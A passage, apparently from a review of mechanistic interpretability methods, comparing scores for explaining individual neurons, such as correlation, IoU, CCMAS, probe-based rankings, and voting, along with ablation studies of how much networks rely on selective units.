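The choice of score also involves a trade-off between sampling error and sensitivity to the label. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* derives bounds on how far a score measured on a sample can be from its true value. For 10,000 inputs, a base rate of 0.1% and units that are on for 5% of inputs, its formulas give a 95% bound of about 0.014 for accuracy, 0.06 for IoU and 0.43 for reversed AUC. Accuracy has the smallest bound, but only because of the thousands of easy inputs that also make it insensitive to the label.

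Insensitivity to missing labels can even be useful. Some researchers test a label by generating images from it and comparing the unit's activations on those images with its activations on an ordinary dataset. They treat all the ordinary images as lacking the concept, although some show it. Reversed AUC and mean difference are popular for this test because these missing labels hardly affect them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, these scores fail to detect labels that are too narrow, and recommend adding a second score that does. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), for example, measures average activation on generated images and how well activations separate them from random images, then adds a correlation on real images.

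Two scores that each fail one test can pass both when combined. F1 does so by combining precision and hit rate. The harmonic mean of AUC and reversed AUC also passed both tests on simulated units, but on one set of real units it just missed the 90% mark for deleted labels.

### Top-and-random sampling

Correlation passes the tests when a researcher computes it over the whole dataset. That requires a label for every input, so several well-known projects have instead used a sample in which half the inputs are those that activate the unit most strongly and half are random. Bills and colleagues (2023) did this when they had one language model explain the neurons of another.

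Oikarinen and colleagues tried it with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. The share of units whose correlation fell when they doubled the labels dropped from almost 100% to 60%. This happens because the sample usually contains none of the added labels, which leaves the score unchanged. If the base rate is 1%, doubling the labels gives each inactive input about a 1% chance of a false label, so the chance that any of 25 random inputs has one is about 22%. In the simulation with perfect units, the score fell in 23% of runs at that base rate and in 3% at a base rate of 0.1%.

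The top half of the sample thus decides most of the result, so correlation becomes close to a measure of precision. This probably explains why Huang and colleagues found very high correlations but rather low F1 scores for some of the explanations they checked from Bills and colleagues. Both papers could have reported a "correlation" for the same neuron and meant quite different things by it.

### Choosing the right concept

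Passing the two checks is a minimum requirement. In the second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested directly whether a score identifies the right concept for a unit. They took units with known concepts, scored every unit against every concept, and sorted all the pairs by score. A good score ranks the correct pairs first.

They measured this with AUPRC again, this time on the list of pairs. At each point down the list, they calculated the share of pairs so far that are correct and the share of all correct pairs that have appeared. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second. It is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one. A random order scores nearly 0, because with 1,000 units and 1,000 concepts only one pair in a thousand is correct.

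The first column below averages over ten sets of units. The second uses the 1,000 class units of a single ImageNet model, and the third adds 400 units for broader classes to that model.

| Score | Average of ten sets | Class units only | With broader classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Cosine | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
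| Hit rate | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Mean difference | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The middle column is the most surprising. When the classes don't overlap, nearly every score is almost perfect, including accuracy and precision, so the choice hardly matters. The scores differ more when some concepts contain others. A unit for one breed of dog has perfect precision for that breed, but also for "dog" and "animal", so precision rates these broader concepts as highly as the right one. Mean difference has trouble with narrower concepts instead, because a "dog" unit is about as active on beagles as on dogs in general. Spearman correlation does badly everywhere because it ranks all the inputs, including thousands on which the unit is almost inactive, and the order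 of those has little to do with the concept.

Correlation led overall, but AUPRC did best in three sets where the concept labels came from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image. That could matter in practice, because researchers who study hidden units often have to rely on such labels. For the bird attributes read out by a probe, even correlation reached only 0.47.

Cosine came second, but its result fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird model's concept units. No other score changed. Adding a constant to a hidden layer's activations doesn't matter functionally, because the next layer's bias can cancel it. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the average first, so there seems to be little reason to use cosine instead.

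### Measuring correlation with human raters

Correlation over all inputs may be the best of these scores, but labelling every input is expensive. Labelling 50,000 images for one neuron and one proposed label costs about $600, according to Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Top Activations*. They also estimate that paid raters are wrong about 23% of the time. At that rate, if a concept appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, using one rater per image would wrongly mark about 11,500 images as showing the concept and correctly mark fewer than 40.

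Their sampling method also favours informative images, but unlike top-and-random sampling, it corrects for this. It uses SigLIP to predict which images show the concept, and picks images more often if they probably contribute a lot to the correlation. It still draws a fifth of the sample uniformly. It then weights each picked image in inverse proportion to its chance of being picked, so the estimate still describes the whole dataset.

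They account for rater errors by replacing majority voting with Bayes' rule. Suppose a concept has a 5% prior probability of being in an image and three raters each have a 23% error rate. If two of them say yes, a majority vote counts the concept as present, but the probability that it is present is only 15%. If all three say yes, the probability is still only 66%. SigLIP can supply a separate prior for each image. Together, the two methods cut the cost of reaching a given accuracy about 40-fold, and they could evaluate 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels for $2,160.

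*Beyond Top Activations* compared five ways of generating labels for hidden neurons in two ImageNet models. The best, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2, and methods based on large language models did no better than simpler ones. The paper attributes this partly to their focus on the strongest activations, which makes their labels too specific. The ranking of Linear Explanations calls for some caution, because the method comes from members of the same group that ran the study and uses SigLIP, which also provided the study's prior. However, an earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), also tried a prior that didn't depend on SigLIP, and Linear Explanations still came first on both models.

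At a correlation of 0.2, the label accounts for about 4% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Rater errors may lower the correlation, but the same method scored only 0.24 and 0.30 in the automated evaluation with SigLIP alone.

### How far known units can stand in for others

Hidden neurons with correlations this low are very different from the units in the tests. All ten sets in the concept-choosing experiment consist of output units, probes or units that researchers had trained to predict a named concept. Each unit was trained to predict one concept, so there is a right answer. A hidden neuron may respond to several unrelated things, in which case no single concept is correct. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too strongly on these results for hidden units.

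The missing-labels and extra-labels tests include two sets of hidden units, but the researchers had to choose a "correct" concept for each unit, and they took the one with the highest IoU. This favors IoU and F1 on those units, though correlation also passed both tests there, with 100% on each. The arithmetic about rare concepts is a stronger argument for applying the result to hidden units, because it doesn't depend on the kind of unit.

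Other researchers have also had few known answers to test against. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) compares labels for final-layer neurons with the true classes, but has to use a different measure for the layer before it. For SAE features, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that benchmarks with known answers are mostly synthetic, and that a more realistic set of altered bird images was designed for another type of model.

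Pooling all the pairs in the second experiment narrows the gap between labelling a unit and ranking units for a concept. If every correct pair outranks every incorrect one, each concept's own unit must also rank first for that concept. But a list of the top 50 neurons contains 49 others, and this design provides no way to check their order or whether they belong on the list. Mean difference may also do worse in the pooled ranking because its scale varies between units, even where it would choose the right label for each.

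None of the tests measures a unit's effect on the output, and Oikarinen and colleagues call this perhaps the most significant limitation of their framework. Tests on output units could not expose this limitation, because there is no later layer in which their activations could go unused.

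## Side-by-side comparisons of concept scores on the same units

Most hidden units have no known function to test a score against, but researchers can compare several scores on the same units. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found units that looked like near-perfect detectors on one score and failed on another. For language models, Fan and colleagues reported that ranking methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but this figure applies to only two pairs of methods, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

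### Units that pass one score and fail another

Gale and colleagues measured about 5,200 hidden units of AlexNet, an early deep network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They used the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it classified correctly. For precision, they took the 60 images that activated a unit most and found the largest share that came from one class. Zhou and colleagues had earlier called a unit an object detector if this share was above 0.75. Another score, CCMAS (class-conditional mean activity selectivity), divides a mean difference by the sum of the two averages:

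CCMAS = (μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ + μ₀),

where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class and μ₀ its average on all other images.

In fc7, the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units measured had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. A value of 0.9 may not mean the same thing on both scales, but the scores also rank individual units differently. In the table, a unit's name gives its layer and number, and precision is for the top 100 images.

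| Unit | CCMAS | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| fc7.31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| fc6.582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc6.1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7.255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| conv5.78 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| conv5.0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Unit fc7.31 has the highest CCMAS of any hidden unit in the study, yet only 11 of its top 100 images come from the same class.

CCMAS can be high for such units because many of them are off for most images. If a single photograph from a class activates a unit and nothing else does, μ₀ is zero and CCMAS is 1. Conversely, if a unit is strongly active on everything and slightly more so on one class, that class can fill the unit's top 100 images while CCMAS stays close to zero. CCMAS also barely separates a unit's best class from its second best. In fc7, the averages were 0.85 and 0.83. One unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, although the most common class among its top images was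 orangutans.

Units fc6.1199 and fc7.255 do well on both scores, and both respond to Monarch butterflies, but Gale and colleagues argue that they are not butterfly detectors. They point out that the 60 images that activate fc6.1199 most include 59 of the 1,241 Monarch photographs, a hit rate of 5%, and that 72 Monarch photographs do not activate it at all. The 5% is weaker evidence than it looks, because a list of 60 images cannot contain more than 5% of 1,241. A better test is the share of Monarch photographs that activate a unit more than every non-Monarch image does, which would be 100% for a unit that separated the class perfectly. No hidden unit separated the class perfectly, and the highest share was 8%, for fc7.255.

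Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that maximizes the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (the share of images outside the class that activate the unit). The best unit, another Monarch one, reached a difference of 0.91, yet they report that over 99% of the images above its threshold were not Monarchs. With a difference of 0.91, the unit must be active on at least 91% of Monarchs and at most 9% of other images. But 9% of the other images is about 65,000 photographs, so even a unit this good is active mostly on the wrong images. By these counts, the share of wrong images is at most about 98%, slightly lower than reported. If half the photographs were Monarchs, the same unit would have a precision above 90%. The high share of wrong images is therefore due more to Monarchs making up only 0.17% of the photographs than to any failing of the unit.

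Across all the units, the correlations between four of the scores were positive but mostly weak, ranging from 0.09 to 0.38. Precision and CCMAS had the highest correlation. Some of the disagreement arises because the scores can assign the same unit to different classes, so these correlations do not measure how much two top-k lists for one class would differ.

The scores agreed much better in the output layer, where each unit has a known class. Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activate each unit and asked people what they showed. When people gave a consistent answer for an output unit, their answer matched the class of the most activating photograph 95% of the time, and the class with the highest CCMAS equally often. In the hidden layer fc6, these figures fell to 23% and 19%, respectively. People recognised an object consistently for only 3% of fc6 units, so these two percentages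 come from about 60 units.

### Network Dissection's bus detectors

Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares the pixels where a unit is active with the pixels that annotators marked as showing a concept. It counts the unit as a detector of that concept if the intersection over union (IoU) of the two areas is above 0.04. This is a low threshold, because two areas of equal size with an IoU of 0.04 overlap on less than 8% of each area's pixels.

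Gale and colleagues took the 49 units that this method had labelled as bus detectors in three networks and tested them on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which came from the three bus classes. Precision in the top 100 images was below 0.6 for every unit, so none would count as a detector under the 0.75 rule. Still, all of them had a higher average activation on buses than on other images, and the highest precision, 0.58, was almost 200 times the base rate.

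IoU and precision ranked these units similarly in VGG-16 but agreed much less in two GoogLeNets. The published figures give a Spearman correlation of 0.96 for the seven units in VGG-16, about 0.4 for the 17 in a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, and 0.35 for the 25 in a GoogLeNet trained on objects. In the object-trained network, the unit with the highest IoU, 0.11, had no buses in its top 100. These correlations cover only units that passed the IoU threshold, and a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. The tests also differed in how they identified buses. Network Dissection used labelled pixels in one set of images, while Gale and colleagues used whole-image labels in another. A unit that responds to rows of windows could cover many bus pixels and still be most active on trains.

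Later comparisons include mutual information. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for analysing recordings of living neurons, found 22,402 significant pairs of neuron and behaviour with mutual information and 19,040 with absolute correlation, using the same kind of significance test. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) looks for neurons that respond to a single concept in a network for tabular data, and derives two scores from mutual information. Saliency is high if few other neurons carry as much information about the concept. Selectivity compares the concept with the others tested, so testing fewer concepts tends to make a neuron look more selective.

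### Six rankings of the same 768 neurons

Gale and colleagues mostly asked how selective a unit is for its best class. Fan and colleagues instead fixed a concept, such as a part-of-speech tag, and used six methods to rank the 768 neurons in a layer for that concept. They did this in BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, three language models of similar design. Four of the methods base their rankings on a probe.

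| Method | How it ranks neurons | Average Jaccard overlap with the other methods | As a shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Average activation on the concept's words minus the average on other words | 0.269 | 42% |
| ElasticNet probe | Size of each neuron's weight in a linear probe trained with both penalties below | 0.258 | 41% |
| Lasso probe | The same, with a penalty on absolute weights that sets most of them to zero | 0.240 | 39% |
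| Ridge probe | The same, with a penalty on squared weights that spreads weight over correlated neurons | 0.177 | 30% |
| IoU | Overlap between the words that activate the neuron above a cut-off and the words with the concept | 0.156 | 27% |
| Gaussian probe | Order in which a probe that assumes bell-shaped activations adds neurons, taking the most informative each time | 0.086 | 16% |
| Random order | | 0.021 | 4% |

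The overlaps are for BERT and are averaged over tags, three layers and lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons. The last column gives s = 2J / (1 + J), where J is the average overlap. Because this formula is concave, s is an upper limit on the average shared fraction. Even the method that agrees best with the others shares at most 42% of its neurons with them on average, well below 60%.

Only two of the 15 pairs among the six methods shared more than 60% of their top neurons. Mean difference and the ElasticNet probe shared up to 66% (a Jaccard overlap of 0.49), and the ElasticNet and Lasso probes shared up to 64% (0.47). Mean difference and Lasso shared 55%. Mean difference and IoU shared at most 30% (0.18), although both work directly from activations, and Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method. Still, every method agreed with the others far more than a random order did. Even two lists that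 share 30% of their neurons have over seven times as many in common as expected by chance.

Fan and colleagues also computed NeuronVote, which measures how much a method's top neurons agree with those of the other methods. They combined the other methods' top neurons into one list by Borda count, in which a neuron gets more points for a higher place in each ranking. A method's NeuronVote is the Jaccard overlap between its own top neurons and that list. Mean difference again scored highest in BERT, at 0.53, and the Gaussian probe lowest, at 0.17.

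Agreement also depended on the layer. In BERT, the ElasticNet probe's NeuronVote fell from 0.54 in layer 6 to 0.39 in layer 12, while mean difference fell only from 0.55 to 0.52. Ridge scored much higher in the last layer of RoBERTa (0.51) than in the last layer of BERT (0.36). Fan and colleagues suggest that neurons in RoBERTa's last layer are highly correlated, which suits Ridge.

### Why mean difference agrees with some probes

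Fan and colleagues find it notable that mean difference and the Lasso and ElasticNet probes choose similar neurons despite their different methods. The methods have more in common than their descriptions suggest. A logistic probe is a linear classifier that outputs a probability. If all its weights are zero and half the examples show the concept, it predicts ½ for every word. With n examples, activations zᵢ and labels yᵢ (1 if the concept is present and 0 if not), the gradient of its average loss with respect to one neuron's weight is then

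−(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ½) zᵢ = −(μ₁ − μ₀) / 4,

which is the mean difference times a constant. If the penalty on absolute weights is strong enough to leave only one neuron, that neuron is the one with the largest absolute mean difference. Later choices can differ, because a neuron that duplicates one already in the probe adds little. Fan and colleagues balanced their examples in this way, so some agreement is built into the mathematics, provided that the probe receives activations on their original scale.

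The scale of the activations may well matter here. Fan and colleagues tried a variant of mean difference that divides each neuron's score by the range of its activations on the concept's words. The variant had a lower NeuronVote than plain mean difference in all nine combinations of model and layer they report. In the last layer, NeuronVote fell from 0.52 to 0.40 in BERT, from 0.58 to 0.33 in RoBERTa and from 0.50 to 0.25 in XLM-R. We would expect this if several methods favour neurons with large activations, but the range is also a noisy measure of scale, so dividing by it could harm the ranking for other reasons.

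### Using a probe to judge a ranking

Before turning to votes, researchers commonly judged a ranking by training a probe on its top neurons and measuring the accuracy. When Fan and colleagues ran this test with 30 BERT neurons, accuracy was 95% for the neurons chosen by Ridge, 93% for Lasso, 92% for mean difference and 91% for IoU. Ridge therefore ranked first by probe accuracy but fourth by average overlap. One explanation is that a linear probe favours neurons selected by another linear probe.

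Antverg and Belinkov (2021) had already shown in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that probe accuracy can be misleading. They ranked neurons for grammatical attributes such as tense and gender using a linear probe (Fan and colleagues' ElasticNet method), a Gaussian probe and mean difference. They then tested each ranking with both probes, using reversed and random rankings as controls. Their 156 test cases covered nine languages and three layers of a multilingual BERT.

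In nearly half the cases, every ranking beat a random one and the random one beat every reversed ranking, as expected. In the other cases, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe did with its own best neurons, and sometimes the opposite happened. When Antverg and Belinkov assigned random labels to words, the Gaussian probe also learned them better than the linear probe did. This suggests that it partly memorises words, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that its neurons are the right ones.

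For short lists, though, the linear probe did better with the neurons the Gaussian probe had chosen than with its own. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) also found that list length matters. Choosing neurons by Lasso-type probe weights works better than choosing them by mean difference for very short lists, but mean difference generally overtakes it between 5 and 10 neurons.

For longer lists of neurons, a probe may hardly distinguish good rankings from random ones. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons in four language models by how well each one separates hallucinated from correct answers to medical questions. In probes, the selected neurons beat random ones mainly in lists of fewer than about 50, and the advantage was gone by about 300. The top-50 lists from different token positions shared at most about three neurons (Jaccard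 overlaps of 0.004 to 0.032). Steering the selected neurons changed the models' output little more than steering random neurons did.

### Encoded information and used information

Because a model may not use everything a probe can detect, Antverg and Belinkov also changed the neurons' activations and checked which word the model predicted. Ideally, only the chosen attribute changes. If that attribute is tense, "sleeps" should become "slept", not "sleep" or "walked". Setting neurons to zero didn't clearly distinguish the rankings, and about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 could usually be zeroed without affecting the output.

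They had more success moving activations from the average for one value of the attribute towards the average for another. They increased the number of neurons until the share of ideal changes stopped growing. The figures below are averages over English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender, in three layers each.

| Ranking | Ideal changes at that point | Neurons moved |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 36% | 44 |
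| Linear probe | 32% | 79 |
| Gaussian probe | 25% | 96 |

Mean difference usually ranked below the other two in evaluations that used a probe, but here it came first with about half as many neurons. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it tends to select neurons the model uses. It also caused more errors of other kinds, so these neurons seem to serve other purposes too. However, the linear probe's ranking gave more ideal changes for English tense in all three layers, and the two rankings were about equally good in XLM-R.

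This test, like a probe, can favour a ranking related to it. It moves each neuron by a multiple of the difference between its two averages, and uses larger multiples for neurons higher in the ranking. When the attribute has two values, ranking by mean difference therefore produces the largest total movement for any given number of neurons. Some of the advantage of mean difference may come from this larger movement.

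### Rankings of language neurons

Some newer comparisons concern neurons that respond to particular languages. The usual score is LAPE (language activation probability entropy), from Tang and colleagues. It takes the share of each language's tokens on which a neuron's activation is positive, scales these shares to add up to 1 across languages, and computes their entropy. The entropy is low if the neuron is active mainly for a few languages. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) points out that the result depends on which languages the researcher includes.

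*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a score that uses the whole distribution of a neuron's activations, including negative ones. It measures how much the distributions for each pair of languages overlap, and selects neurons whose distributions for one language, or a small group, differ from the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selected 4,587 neurons, and the new score selected 2,972 neurons for single languages. The lists share 989 neurons (a Jaccard overlap of 0.15), far more than the 30 or so expected by chance among roughly 458,000 neurons, but two thirds of the new score's neurons are not on LAPE's list.

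The researchers also compared the distributions in other ways. Three alternatives that, like the original, do not depend on the scale of the activations gave almost the same list, with Jaccard overlaps of 0.92 to 0.99. Two distances that do depend on scale gave overlaps of only 0.47 and 0.58, mostly because their lists were longer. The one with an overlap of 0.47 selected 5,603 neurons. Judging from the overlaps and list lengths, its list includes about 92% of the original 2,972 neurons, and the other list includes about 96%. The order within the lists still mattered. When the researchers cut the longer lists to 2,972 neurons, intervening on them did much less damage to the target languages than intervening on the original selection. According to the paper, the scale-dependent distances rank the neurons with the largest variance first.

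### Does agreement make a neuron more likely to be right?

Fan and colleagues based their evaluation on the hypothesis that neurons chosen by several methods are more informative. They acknowledge the main danger, which is that similar methods can form a "lobby" and outvote a method that finds different neurons. They hoped to reduce this risk by including diverse methods, but three of their six were linear probes that differed only in the penalty, and mean difference is mathematically close to two of these.

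*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) still uses voting to look for emotion-sensitive neurons in a model that handles images and text, combining four rankings with a Borda count. It describes the disagreement between them as "informative rather than a defect". However, a neuron missing from one ranking gets the worst possible place there, so a neuron that appears in only one ranking is unlikely to place high overall. Two of the four rankings also measure nearly the same thing, how many standard deviations a neuron's average for an emotion lies from a reference average, so they probably tend to place the same neurons high.

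*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) combines two attribution methods, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer. The paper masked the 30% of neurons with the lowest combined rank, and 65.9% of these were in the bottom 30% under both methods. Unrelated rankings would give 30%, so the two methods do agree. But they also generally overlapped more than most of the other pairs did, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared bias.

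Some evidence supports voting. Mean difference, the linear probe and the Gaussian probe come in the same order in Fan and colleagues' overlaps as in Antverg and Belinkov's intervention test, though this test favours mean difference. The study of language neurons tested voting more directly by intervening separately on neurons selected by both scores and on those selected by only one. In Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller SmolLM3-3B, the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages and measured the rise in the model's loss on Wikipedia text.

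| Model | Chosen by | Neurons | Rise in loss, target language | Rise in loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Both scores | 989 | 0.265 | 0.001 |
| Llama | New score only | 1,983 | 0.295 | 0.004 |
| Llama | LAPE only | 3,598 | 0.103 | 0.021 |
| SmolLM3 | Both scores | 749 | 0.331 | 0.001 |
| SmolLM3 | New score only | 1,505 | 0.707 | 0.003 |
| SmolLM3 | LAPE only | 3,213 | 0.150 | 0.049 |

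The shared neurons are the most specific to their language, as the voting hypothesis predicts, and each does about nine times as much damage as a neuron that only LAPE chose. But the neurons that only the new score chose do more damage in total than the shared ones, and in SmolLM3 about as much per neuron, so keeping only the shared neurons would discard most of the effect. The worry about Antverg and Belinkov's test was that the effects might come simply from pushing neurons a long way. That does not explain the damage here, because moving random neurons in Llama by the same number of standard deviations raised the loss by only 0.013, against 1.198 for the new score's full selection.

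A vote can miss neurons that only one score finds. In Llama, the new score selected 188 neurons for English, and 70% of them had a negative average activation on English text, so a score that counts only positive activations would overlook them. Replacing the activations of all 188 raised the loss on English by 1.47, while doing the same to the 61 English neurons that LAPE selected raised it by 0.004. This is close to a case that Fan and colleagues had considered "more theoretical than practical", in which a new method might find entirely different neurons and lose the vote. But the result also depends on the intervention. When the researchers instead set the 188 neurons to zero, which is close to their normal activation on English, the loss rose by only 0.011.

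## Ablating the units that respond most selectively

The scores compared so far describe how units respond to a concept. To find out whether a network relies on its most responsive units, researchers remove them and measure the damage. A 2018 test on image classifiers found almost no relationship between response and damage. Later studies found one, but only after changing which units they compared or how they measured the damage.

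### Class selectivity and loss in three networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a small fully connected network that reads handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They measured each unit's selectivity with CCMAS (the difference between two average activations divided by their sum), using the class that activated the unit most on average. They then set the unit to zero on every input and measured how much the loss on test images rose.

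In the digit network, the Spearman correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss when that unit was removed was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues repeated the tests with mutual information, which also gives higher scores to units that carry a little information about many classes. It was also a poor predictor in general, although it seemed somewhat related to damage in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network. They warned that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

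### Ranking across layers and within them

Amjad and colleagues replied that a ranking of the whole network mixes layers that are not comparable. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), with 35 to 50 training runs per setting. They ranked neurons by mutual information and by "KL selectivity", the largest difference between a neuron's activations on any one class and its activations overall. Then they removed neurons cumulatively from one end of the ranking and tracked the classification error.

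When both hidden layers of an MNIST network were ranked together, removing the neurons with the least mutual information did more damage than removing random ones. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and large in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The lowest-ranked neurons were mostly in the first layer. Each detects a general pattern that carries little information about the digit by itself, but the second layer needs those patterns to identify the digit.

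This can reverse a correlation, an effect statisticians call Simpson's paradox. In a made-up example, two first-layer neurons have 0.05 and 0.10 bits of mutual information with the class, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points, respectively. Two second-layer neurons have 0.30 and 0.40 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more informative neuron lowers accuracy more, but across all four neurons the Spearman correlation between mutual information and accuracy loss is −0.6.

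When Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons within each layer separately, the result generally reversed. In networks with ReLU activations, removing the most informative neurons first usually did more damage than random removal, and removing the least informative first did less. In the second layer of the FashionMNIST network, however, removing neurons with low KL selectivity did more damage than removing random ones. The relationship was also weak in networks with sigmoid activations and in networks trained with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations during training.

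The reply explains only part of what Morcos and colleagues found, because they also looked at each layer separately. Most of the negative correlation in their CIFAR-10 network came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. But their convolutional networks used batch normalization, one of the settings where Amjad and colleagues also found little relationship. Morcos and colleagues also removed units one at a time, which often has a negligible effect in a network with many spare neurons.

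A control group with the same distribution over layers avoids the problem of mixed layers. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports removing 2,672 neurons from Pythia-160M, a small language model, that had a match in another model, GPT-2. The control was to remove equally many unmatched neurons, distributed over layers in the same way. Removing the matched neurons did far more damage, and their depth can't explain the difference.

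### Damage to a single class

The second reply was about how to measure damage. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units from image networks one at a time and measured accuracy separately for each class. One unit in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. These figures are consistent because an average drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes totals 73 points, about half of which comes from these two classes. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

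Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding that ablating more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy. However, they found that it does more damage to the class whose accuracy falls most, and they call selectivity a good predictor of this damage. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, accept that this second relationship exists but describe it as relatively weak, with a correlation of about −0.22 (negative because they count a drop in accuracy as a negative change). "Weak" seems the better description, since a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variance.

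Response scores were much better at predicting which class would be harmed most by ablating a unit. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict this class from the unit's selectivity for every class, then tested it on units from two networks it had not seen. It was right 38.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for a uniform guess among 365 classes. Using correlation with the class instead gave 38.3%, and IoU with visual concepts gave 38.7%. The choice of score hardly mattered here, although selectivity scores often give different results for individual units.

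The worst-hit class is the one with the largest of 365 measured drops, so its drop would look large even if a unit's effects fell on classes at random. Zhou and colleagues checked this by removing random directions in activation space instead of units. The drops in the worst-hit classes were smaller than when they removed units, so some of the specialisation does belong to the units.

A small group of units can account for nearly all of a network's ability to recognise a class. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier by how much removing each one harmed the recognition of ski resorts. The top four respond to snow, mountains, trees and houses. Removing the top 20 lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing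 gives 50%. Accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Removing the other 492 units instead left accuracy on ski resorts at 77.7%.

This ranking used ablation, so it does not test selectivity. But Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes matched visual concepts better, by IoU, than units important to one class or none. This may help explain why class selectivity predicts damage so poorly. A snow detector, for example, would help recognise several kinds of scene, so it would not be very selective for any of them. Morcos and colleagues had noted that they measured selectivity only for classes, and that their result might not hold for features such as snow.

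### Units that a probe finds useful

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, tested whether the units most useful to a linear probe are also the ones the network needs. They used four image networks, including AlexNet. For each class and layer, they divided the units into 16 equal groups by selectivity (here, a unit's mean difference for the class) and magnitude (its overall level of activation). They trained a probe on each group to recognise the class, then set the group's activations to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers.

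Probes did best with groups of units that were strongly selective, either for the class or against it. The damage from removing units was concentrated in far fewer groups. The group that was both most selective for the class and most active did the most damage in all four networks, and in AlexNet and VGG-16 few other groups mattered. Removing this group from one layer of AlexNet lowered the correct answer's rank by nearly 300 places for bookcases, but never by more than 60 for juncos, a kind of bird. Removing the units selective against a class had no effect on recognising it, even though probes performed very well with them.

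Part of this pattern follows from the design. The two quantities are essentially the difference and the sum of a unit's average activations on the class and on other images, so units that are high on both are the ones most active on the class. Setting a unit to zero changes little on images where it was already close to zero. Units selective against juncos are relatively inactive on juncos, and Hayne and colleagues measured the damage only on images of the class being tested. These units might still stop the network from classifying other birds as juncos, but this test could not detect that.

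Magnitude also helps explain the results of Morcos and colleagues, because CCMAS can give the maximum score even to a unit that barely activates.

In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) chose ten highly selective neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. All ten had a selectivity of 0.999 or 1.000, where 1 means perfect separation. He also gave each neuron a causal score based on how far the model's output vector moved when he removed or doubled the neuron. These scores ranged from 0.084 for a mushroom neuron to 0.310 for a fashion-model neuron. Selectivity was nearly the same for all ten, so it couldn't rank them by effect. The evidence is thin, since there are only ten neurons and one caption describes a neuron as having zero causal effect where the table lists 0.207.

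### Grammar and language units in language models

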